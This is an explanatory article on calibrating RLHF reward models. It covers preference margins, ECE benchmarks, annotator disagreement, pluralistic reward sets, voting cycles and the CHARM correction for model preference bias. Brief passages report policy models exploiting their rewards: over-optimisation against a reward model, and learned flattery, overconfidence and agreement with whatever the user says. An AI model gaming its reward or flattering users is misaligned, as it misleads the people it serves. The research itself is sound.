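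In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested preference calibration on a large set of held-out comparisons. They grouped the pairs by margin, plotted how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer, and compared the results with the logistic curve. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, meaning its higher-scoring answers won a little more often than the margins implied.

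If reinforcement learning raises a policy model's reward by 2 points, calibrated margins imply that people will prefer the new model's answers to the old model's about 88% of the time. According to Bai and colleagues, this holds only if the answers resemble those in the training data and the scores stay within the range covered by the calibration curve.

One example in the paper is a question about how American presidential elections work. The better answer apologises for not knowing, while the worse one is fluent and detailed but contains errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly favoured the worse answer. This was the most extreme of three confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three, the models rated a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of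 ignorance. People had written both answers, but the reward models were trained only on text from language models, so a good calibration curve on the usual data did not predict such mistakes.

Reinforcement learning pushes answers out of the usual range too. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policy models on the scores of one reward model and used the other only to check the results. The two reward models' average scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

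The divergence is consistent with the calibration curve. Scores may be too high for some answers and too low for others, and these errors can balance across ordinary pairs. But training a policy model on the scores makes overrated answers more common, because training favors high-scoring answers. The reward model trained on the other half of the data has partly different errors, so it doesn't overrate the same answers to the same extent. The experiment can't detect errors that both reward models share, which is why Bai and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They also asked crowdworkers to compare policy models from different points in training, and the resulting Elo scores didn't match the predictions from rewards either.

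High-scoring answers are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the answers came from the earliest language model, 70% when they were selected by best-of-N sampling, and 67% when they came from models trained with reinforcement learning. To address this, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from the newest policy models about once a week, then retrained the reward model on the old and new comparisons together. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy model trained with the mixed data. This result supports using fresh data but doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

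### Newer measurements

More recent studies have measured calibration across many reward models. Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one right answer among four, and evaluated nearly all the Bradley-Terry models on its leaderboard. They needed a probability for each of the four answers. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, provides one:

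P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_j) over all answers).

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the four answers probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but not always. The ranking by ECE agreed most with the rankings for safety and staying on topic, and least with those for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a single mistake can ruin a mathematical answer, so a reward model's confidence is less informative for mathematics than for tasks where quality varies by degrees.

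The formula printed in the paper divides each score by the sum of the four scores, without first exponentiating them. If the researchers applied it to raw scores, these figures depend on the free constant. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give the top answer 67%, but adding 10 to each score would reduce that to 28%, even though a Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions from both sets.

A choice among four answers also raises a question that pairs do not. Thies and colleagues distinguish calibration for pairs, for the top choice and for the full ranking. Suppose a reward model gives a short, a medium and a long answer the same score. It then predicts that all six possible rankings are equally common. The two audiences below, adapted from the paper's counterexamples, differ from that prediction in different ways:

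| Ranking, best first | Prediction | Audience 1 | Audience 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Short, long, medium | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Medium, short, long | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Medium, long, short | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Long, short, medium | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Long, medium, short | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

In audience 1, every pair of answers splits the votes evenly, as predicted, but the medium answer is the favourite of only a sixth of the people instead of the predicted third. In audience 2, each answer is the favourite of a third of the people, as predicted, but two thirds of the people prefer the short answer to the long one instead of the predicted half. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration for the full ranking guarantees calibration for pairs and for favourites, but that neither of those guarantees the other. A good calibration curve for pairs, like the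 one from 2022, therefore doesn't show how well a reward model predicts the favourite among 16 answers.

*RewardUQ* trained reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on up to 273,000 comparisons and measured their calibration on response pairs from RewardBench. Most had an ECE below 0.10. The smaller models made many predictions near 50%, and their rarer confident predictions were slightly too confident. Reward models in general may be less well calibrated than these results suggest, because *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly for low calibration error on other data.

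RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench all label one answer as correct. The ECE on these tests therefore measures how well a reward model's margin predicts the probability that the higher-scoring answer is correct. That probability can differ from the share of people who would choose the answer. A reward model that scored every correct answer 10 points above the wrong ones would have an ECE close to zero, even if a third of users preferred some of the wrong answers.

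### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need calibrated margins at all. Image classifiers are useful despite their overconfidence, they point out, because users mostly care about the predicted class. In the same way, a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. For any two answers, the learned scores r̂ and the true rewards r should satisfy

(r̂_A − r̂_B) × (r_A − r_B) > 0.

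They call this order consistency. It holds whenever the learned score is some increasing function of the true reward, however distorted the margins are.

The argument is correct for best-of-N and for DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model, since neither uses the size of the margins. On this basis, Sun and colleagues propose a simpler reward model, a classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won or lost its comparison. They compared it with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs and found it an effective alternative.

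Calibrated margins are useful even in best-of-N because real reward models misrank some responses. The margins indicate which choices are doubtful, so a developer can pass those to a person or a stronger model. *WildReward* suggests this kind of approach.

Sun and colleagues limit their claim to methods that sample answers and select among them, and to contextual bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with one decision at a time. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model is different because its optimum depends on the size of the margins.

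Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty β. This miscalibration is harmless in principle, because developers already choose β by trial and error and can halve it to compensate.

They can't compensate for uneven distortion. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equal probability, β is 1, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A distorted reward model keeps the order but scores the middle answer almost as high as the best one:

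| Answer | True reward | Optimal probability | Distorted reward | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 9% | 0 | 7% |
| Middle | 1 | 24% | 1.9 | 44% |
| Best | 2 | 67% | 2 | 49% |

The policy model now gives the middle answer almost as often as the best one. Lowering β would make the best answer more common, but no value of β restores all three probabilities, because changing β scales every margin by the same factor.

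Margins can also be too large for one kind of prompt and too small for another. Suppose the better answer should lead by 2 points on both practical questions and poems, but the reward model gives it a lead of 4 on practical questions and 1 on poems. With β = 1, training should multiply the odds of the better answer by 7.4 in both cases, but it would multiply them by 55 for practical questions and by 2.7 for poems. Setting β to 2 would correct the multiplier for practical questions but lower the one for poems to 1.6, which is even further from 7.4.

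A low ECE does little to ensure accurate reward margins, because it measures gaps in probability. Suppose a reward model predicts that 99% of people will prefer one answer to another, and the true figure is 99.9%. That error adds less than 0.01 to the ECE. But the predicted margin is 4.6 and the true margin is 6.9, which changes the optimal policy's odds of choosing that answer over the other by a factor of ten at β = 1. Sun and colleagues derive error bounds that reflect how hard it is to estimate margins for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, even with plenty of data, and they advise comparing answers of similar quality.

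How much this matters in practice depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average score from each and, in its original form, divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This removes the free constant and the overall scale, so halving all the rewards has no effect. It also removes any difference in scale between practical questions and poems, even a real one, so a prompt where people barely care which answer they get ends up with margins as large as any other prompt's. It does not remove distortion among the answers to a single prompt, such as that shown in the table.

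The penalty may also be so weak that the optimal policy model gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and again only the order of the scores matters. Bai and colleagues set the penalty to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. But a real policy model can't optimize its answer to each prompt independently, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Training therefore weighs gains on some prompts against losses on others by comparing average rewards. Suppose one version of the policy model always gets a reward of 2, and another gets 0 on half the prompts and 3.5 on the rest. The first version has the higher average, 2 against 1.75. Squaring the rewards keeps every pair of answers in the same order, but the second version now has the higher average, 6.1 against 4.

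The calibrated score is not necessarily the ideal reward. Bai and colleagues used it directly because earlier researchers had, but write that there is "no good reason" to do so. They expected that penalizing bad answers more heavily might improve a policy model's worst behaviour. This would deliberately widen the score differences between low-scoring answers, so the rewards used in training would no longer match how often people choose one answer over another.

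## Which human judgments the score should match

A reward model that gives answer A a 60% chance of beating answer B is right if 60% of people choose A. That could happen because each person is nearly indifferent and chooses A six times out of ten, or because 60% of people always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. A policy model that always gives answer A would bother nobody much in the first case, but would let down the same 40% of its users every time in the second.

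If people choose response A over response B 60% of the time, each person may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. A single label per pair can't distinguish these cases, because it is A with probability 0.6 in both. Labels from a hundred different people don't help, because about 60 of them choose A in both cases. A researcher would have to ask the same people the same question again. Those who chose A the first time would repeat that choice only 60% of the time in the first case, but always in the second.

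Forced choices can also produce this result. Suppose only 20% of people prefer A, and the other 80% have no preference but must choose, so they pick at random. A again gets 60% of the votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimator can separate such cases using anonymous two-way labels. Letting people abstain would reveal the difference in this example.

All these cases are the same for preference calibration because it compares predictions with shares of votes, but what a developer should do about the other 40% depends on the case.

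### When several votes become one label

Some data sets do contain several votes per pair, but developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. This makes people look more united than they are. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of nine random annotators will have a majority for A 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority labels learns 73%:

| Annotators per pair | Majority for A if 60% prefer A | Margin learned | Majority for A if 80% prefer A | Margin learned |
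|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | 90% | 2.15 |
| 9 | 73% | 1.01 | 98% | 3.91 |

Cheng, Asi and Duchi analyse this effect in *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) for logistic regression, where the prediction depends on a weighted sum of features. Training on every vote recovers both the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted winner, and their size, which determines the confidence. Training on majority labels recovers the direction but inflates the size roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of annotators, so adding annotators makes the calibration worse. In experiments on real data, training on majority labels also gave uncalibrated predictions, and training on every vote gave better predictions.

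Majority labels have an advantage when the assumed model of the annotators is wrong, for instance because some annotators are much more careful than others. Cheng and colleagues show that in this case the direction learned from all votes stops improving as annotators are added, while the direction learned from majority labels keeps improving. A developer who only needs to rank responses correctly, as in best-of-N, might therefore prefer majority labels.

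### How often people disagree, and about what

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two data sets previously released only in aggregate. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators judged each pair as a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

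They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

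The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
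| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and preferring either one is not a mistake. Deciding what caused a disagreement also takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). But errors account for a minority of the disagreements in both data sets, so treating all dissenting votes as noise is hard to justify.

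A reward model should give a divided pair a small margin. Zhang and colleagues trained several models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each data set. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings directly, from labels combined across annotators. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was:

| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
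| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The researchers describe the gaps for divided pairs as similar to those for agreed pairs. In these figures, the gaps for divided pairs fall between those for agreed pairs and ties, but the order is still wrong because the most sharply divided pairs have a larger gap than divided pairs overall.

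Training on every vote made the Bradley-Terry model less confident, lowering its average probability for the preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67 in MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed. But a small margin still did not indicate a divided pair. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they learned from majority labels or from all votes.

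The proposed alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, so the difference between two rewards also has a mean and a variance. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' votes. The variance distinguishes pairs that most annotators consider tied from pairs that divide them, which a single margin of zero cannot do. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will significantly prefer one answer and 23% the other.

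This model raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and ranked answers as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. A variant that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but ranked answers slightly less accurately. The largest gains in AUROC were about 0.16, but many divided pairs still go undetected.

Zhang and colleagues also used the second variant to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge preferred the complying answer every time, so a model whose developer had chosen a cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

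### Matching the split with several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward functions, with weights that add up to one, instead of adding a variance to one score. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the functions that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.6.

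Exact agreement is too much to ask, so the definition allows an average squared error of ε:

average of (weight favouring the first answer − share of annotators favouring it)² ≤ ε.

This requirement is stricter than preference calibration because it checks each pair separately. A model that always predicts 50% satisfies preference calibration but fails this requirement on pairs where people agree.

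The main theorem states that the number of reward functions needed is at most proportional to 1/ε and does not grow with the number of annotators or prompts. A simple version of the argument is to pick k people at random and give each one a reward function that reproduces their choices. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, but nobody observes people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP.

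In practice they build the set one function at a time. They train the first reward model to predict the shares of votes, and each later one to predict the remaining error. They trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B on each of four data sets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from models' scores instead of people. On all four, a set of two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could achieve by voting for one answer. The gains levelled off at about six functions.

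A set of reward functions can easily predict a split in preferences better than a single function whose vote counts as a prediction of 100%. When 60% of people prefer A, a single vote for A has a squared error of 0.16, while two functions that disagree predict 50%, for an error of 0.01. But one Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 predicts 60%, with no error. The set is more useful for training a separate policy model on each function, which produces models that differ roughly as people do. A developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or sample a model in proportion to its weight.

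The method needs several votes per pair but no record of who cast them. Many different populations would produce the same shares of votes, so without that record the functions don't correspond to actual groups of people.

### Correcting for individual raters

With a record of who gave which rating, a developer can correct for personal habits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the rating that person j gives an answer as

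rating = α_j × reward + β_j + noise,

where the offset β_j describes how generous the person is and the slope α_j how strongly they react to differences in quality. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 2. A generous rater with an offset of 70 and a slope of 5 gives them 75 and 80 out of 100. A strict rater with an offset of 20 and a slope of 20 gives them 40 and 60.

Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each one towards the average of all raters, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

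ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Suppose the average offset is 50, one person's estimated offset is 70, and τ² is 100. If V is 300 because the person has rated few answers, ω is 0.25 and the corrected offset is 55. If further ratings reduce V to 25, ω rises to 0.8 and the offset to 66.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a data set of conversations rated from 0 to 100 by people in 75 countries, using 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each. A single slope and offset for everyone predicted new ratings with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 25.52 points. Estimating them separately for each person reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the common fit.

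Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. But a rater's offset applies to every answer that person rates, so it cancels out of the margin between two answers. Correcting it improves the predicted ratings without changing which answer the person is predicted to prefer, or by how much. Correcting the slopes changes the size of the margins but not the order of the answers, as long as the slopes are positive, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%.

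The method requires a persistent identifier for each rater and about five numerical ratings from that person. With around three ratings, it did worse than the common fit. Demographic data were no substitute, because only gender, of six characteristics, was related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance. The correction also worsened predictions for 28.1% of raters. It moves raters with the fewest ratings furthest towards the average, which is a drawback if those raters mostly come from underrepresented groups. On MultiPref, which uses ordered categories instead of a continuous scale, the gain was only 0.47%.

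Someone who likes short answers and someone who likes long ones rank the same answers in opposite orders, so they differ in more than offset and slope. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) handles this by learning general features and giving each person their own weights on them. A weight on length can then be positive for one person and negative for another.

### Preferences that no score can fit

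Even if every person has a consistent ranking, the group may not. Suppose equal thirds of the population rank a plain, a technical and a playful explanation of the same topic as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Technical | Playful |
| 2 | Technical | Playful | Plain |
| 3 | Playful | Plain | Technical |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer plain to technical, groups 1 and 2 prefer technical to playful, and groups 2 and 3 prefer playful to plain. Each preference has a two-thirds majority. No score can follow all three majorities, because it would have to put plain above technical, technical above playful, and playful above plain. This cycle is called the Condorcet paradox in voting theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, some score agrees with every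 majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score margin of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The three margins around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Each prediction is off by 17 percentage points, yet the expected calibration error is zero, as it is whenever all answers get the same score. Three reward functions, one for each group, would match all the votes exactly.

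It is less clear how common cycles are among real answers. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic. They also prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each person's ranking is random, with better answers more likely to come early. Under that assumption, the whole population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and contain no cycles. The theorem's cycles arise from majorities that occur by chance in a limited panel, so they are weak evidence that a single score misrepresents the population.

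Where cycles do exist, a model can represent them by giving each answer several numbers instead of one, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In the simplest version, answers are points on a plane, and the preference between two answers depends on the angle from one to the other, so three points around a circle can each beat the next. On four data sets constructed to be cyclic, this model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got 50% to 63%. A single score per answer could not have done much better, because it can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

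A policy model can learn from such preferences without any score. Nash learning from human feedback trains it to produce answers that no competing policy model can beat on average. In the example above, the trained model would give each explanation a third of the time. The method protects minorities only when no answer wins every comparison. If 51% of people prefer one answer to each of the others, the optimal policy gives that answer every time, unless training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

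Mixed groups cause trouble even without a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers:

| Answer | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 9 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

If each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, Y beats X by less than half a percentage point, but X beats Z with 86% of the votes and Y beats Z with only 63%. Once the training data include comparisons with Z, DPO ranks X above Y, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The scores of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to collect.

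### The case for a single score

A developer who offers one policy model to everyone usually still needs a single ordering of the answers. Best-of-N sampling has to return one of the N answers, and even a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions needs a rule for which one to use. Most pairs also aren't very divisive, since 61% in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2 did not count as diverging.

A single score can also protect minorities better than a vote. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for the first. The other 10% find the second answer offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.1 for the second, so the average favours the harmless answer. But the second would win 56% of the votes, and a reward model with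 perfectly calibrated margins would score it higher. A single score could represent the better compromise here, but that requires information about how strongly people feel, which plain votes leave out.

Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. They also note that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's views.

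Reproducing the annotators' split makes little sense when one side is mistaken. If 30% of annotators prefer the hot-water advice for a wine stain because it is better written, the reward functions that favour hot water will have a combined weight of 0.3 in a pairwise calibrated set. Sampling policy models by weight would then give some users the bad advice.

### What people choose and what is right

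The same votes imply different probabilities depending on what the score is meant to predict. Suppose five annotators judge which of two answers is correct, each is independently right 70% of the time, and they split three to two. The best estimate of the share of people who would choose the majority's answer may be close to 60%. But if both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the probability that the majority is right is 70%, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's votes and leave one. With a four-to-one split, the majority's vote share is 80% and its probability of being right is 93%.

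*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds errors of this kind across 39 data sets labelled by people. Vote shares were underconfident when used as probabilities, while statistical models that combine the votes, such as those that estimate each annotator's reliability, were overconfident.

More votes make the majority more reliable only if people tend to be right. When most annotators prefer a fluent mistake to an admission of ignorance, extra votes only make the wrong choice look more certain. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists long-windedness, overconfidence and agreement with whatever the user says among the habits that policy models may pick up by exploiting their rewards. Some of this comes from errors in the reward model, but even a reward model with calibrated margins would reward flattery and unfounded confidence if people prefer them.

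Developers can measure the two targets separately when answers can be checked. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* test reward models against human preferences and, separately, against correctness. The correctness test uses 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and programming, with 32 answers to each prompt, each labeled correct or incorrect. A reward model that predicts votes well but often picks wrong answers has learned what people like, and calibrating it better to votes would not fix those errors.

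No such check exists for much of the advice people ask for. An annotator comparing two answers about a persistent cough or a debt votes within minutes, before anyone could know which advice would help. A developer who wants the score to reflect whether advice helped needs other labels, such as experts' judgments or users' reports some weeks later.

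## Correcting a bias towards particular models with a score offset

Few people vote on any single pair of answers, but Arena has collected enough votes overall to rate whole language models. Researchers can use these ratings to check a reward model on answers that nobody has voted on. If people prefer one language model to another 60% of the time, its answers should also get the higher reward about 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compared five reward models with the ratings and found that the reward models overrate some language models. Their remedy, CHARM (Chatbot Arena calibrated reward modelling), uses a constant offset, which they add to the reward score of every answer from the overrated model.

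### Rewards that exceed the ratings

Zhu and colleagues used five reward models to score 24 language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions. For each reward model, they averaged the scores of each language model and compared the averages with the language models' known Elo scores. The correlation was strongly positive for all five reward models, but a few language models scored far higher than their Elo scores would predict.

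The clearest case is Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO (SimPO for short), which academic researchers made by giving Google's Gemma-2-9b-it further training on preference data. Some reward models scored its answers above those of much higher-rated models. AlpacaEval's judge has the same blind spot:

| Language model | Elo score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1285 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1272 | 50.7% |
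| Llama 3.1 405B | 1269 | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1256 | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1247 | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 1216 | 72.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1201 | 34.9% |

These win rates already include AlpacaEval's correction for length, so long answers alone are unlikely to explain the result.

Zhu and colleagues say a reward model has model preference bias when it scores one policy model's answers higher than human ratings justify. A high average reward is not enough to show this bias, because people may like that model's answers.

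The excess may have come from SimPO's training. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, name the preference data they used, in which the reward model ArmoRM had chosen the better answers. SimPO therefore learned to write answers that ArmoRM scores highly. Other reward models would overrate those answers to the extent that they share ArmoRM's errors. The training raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. Some of the improvement was real, since Arena voters rated SimPO level with Google's Gemma model three times its size.

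SimPO is probably not an isolated case. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 language models in the AlpacaEval collection, many of the 60 with the highest average rewards were small, preference-optimised models, mostly with around 7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that reward models favour a whole class of models with similar training. However, many of the 228 have no Arena Elo score against which to measure how much of their reward is undeserved.

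*One Bias After Another* provides independent evidence from five other reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how probable an answer is under that model compared with the median of the other nine. A high value means the answer reads like that model's own writing. They then correlated these values with the rewards for 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Correlations of that size account for 4% to 16% of the variance in the answers' reward ranks. The study didn't compare the rewards with human ratings of the language models, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

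### The mismatch degree

To measure the bias, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates. Let O be the language model suspected of being overrated and R a reference model. Their Elo scores imply a win rate P for O. The reward model implies another, which is the average of its preference probabilities over N prompts:

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ σ(s_O − s_R),

where s_O and s_R are the reward scores of the two answers to the same prompt. The mismatch degree is

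|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The denominator is the largest possible error for a given P, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The absolute value removes the sign of the error, so the result doesn't show whether O is overrated (P̂ greater than P) or underrated (P̂ less than P).

SimPO is 56 Elo points behind GPT-4o-mini, the reference model, so P is 0.42. A reward model from the company Skywork had a mismatch degree of 0.639. Multiplying that by 0.58 (1 − P) and adding 0.42 gives P̂ ≈ 0.79. The reward model's scores therefore imply that people prefer SimPO almost four times out of five, whereas the Elo scores imply that a modest majority prefers GPT-4o-mini.

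A low mismatch degree is harder to interpret. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a P̂ of 0.5 and a mismatch degree of only 0.14 on this pair. BTRM, the least biased of the five reward models by this measure, had a mismatch degree of 0.162. If its error favoured SimPO, it gave SimPO a win rate of about 51%, so it may not have scored either model's answers consistently higher than the other's.

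The same problem affects an experiment with generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of returning a score. Zhu and colleagues had six of them choose between SimPO's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to 1,000 prompts, in shuffled order. The reported mismatch degrees imply that the Elo-based target for SimPO was about 29%.

| Judge | Choices for SimPO | Mismatch degree |
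|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 662 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 499 | 0.296 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 432 | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 365 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 213 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | 233 | 0.07 |

Llama-3.1-8B split its choices almost evenly, so its mismatch could come from a moderate bias towards SimPO or from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, both chose SimPO less often than the target rate, though the researchers describe them as nearly perfectly aligned with human preferences and suggest that training for reasoning may reduce the bias. DeepSeek-R1 was also judging answers from a closely related model, so a bias towards its own model family could have offset a bias towards SimPO.

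### Finding the offset

CHARM needs new answers but no new human votes. Zhu and colleagues drew 20,000 instructions at random from Preference700K, a collection that combines eight sources of preference data, and had SimPO and GPT-4o-mini answer each one. The reward model scored all the answers. The researchers then looked for the offset Δ that makes the reward model's win rate equal to the Elo-implied one:

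(1/N) · Σ σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) = P.

Raising Δ raises every term in the sum, so the average increases from 0 towards 1, and exactly one offset gives each target in between. The researchers approach that offset in small steps that reduce the squared difference between the average and the target.

Suppose there are only four prompts, on which O leads R by margins of 3, 2, 1 and −1, and O is rated 70 Elo points below R, for a target of 0.40. The average win probability is 0.71, so the mismatch degree is 0.31/0.60, or about 0.51. The offset that brings the average down to 0.40 is about −1.92:

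| Prompt | Margin | Probability that O wins | Margin with offset | Probability with offset | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.75 | O | O |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.52 | O | O |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.92 | 0.28 | O | R |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | −2.92 | 0.05 | R | R |
| Average | | 0.71 | | 0.40 | | |

Setting the offset to the difference in log-odds between the two averages would make it too small. The log-odds of 0.71 and 0.40 differ by about 1.3, but an offset of −1.3 would leave O with a win rate above 0.40. The logistic curve is flat at large margins, so a small shift barely changes the win probability for the first pair.

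### From probabilities back to labels

The last two columns of the table become the new training data. For each prompt, the answer with the higher score after the offset counts as preferred. In the example, only the third label changes, because O led by less than 1.92 there. The relabelling turns O's narrowest wins into losses. The Elo scores supply only the target win rate, one number for all 20,000 pairs. The reward model's existing margins determine which pairs change, so there is no direct evidence that people would prefer R's answer in those pairs.

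O still wins two of the four relabelled pairs, or 50%, although the offset was chosen to give it 40%. More data wouldn't close this gap, because O would still win half the pairs if there were a hundred at each of the four margins. The offset brings O's average win probability to 40%, but a label records only whether the probability for a pair is above one half, so 0.52 and 0.75 both count as full wins.

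The error can also go the other way. Suppose O led by exactly 1.3 on every prompt. The offset would then be about −1.7, making every margin −0.4. That margin corresponds to a 40% chance of winning, but O would lose every pair after relabelling.

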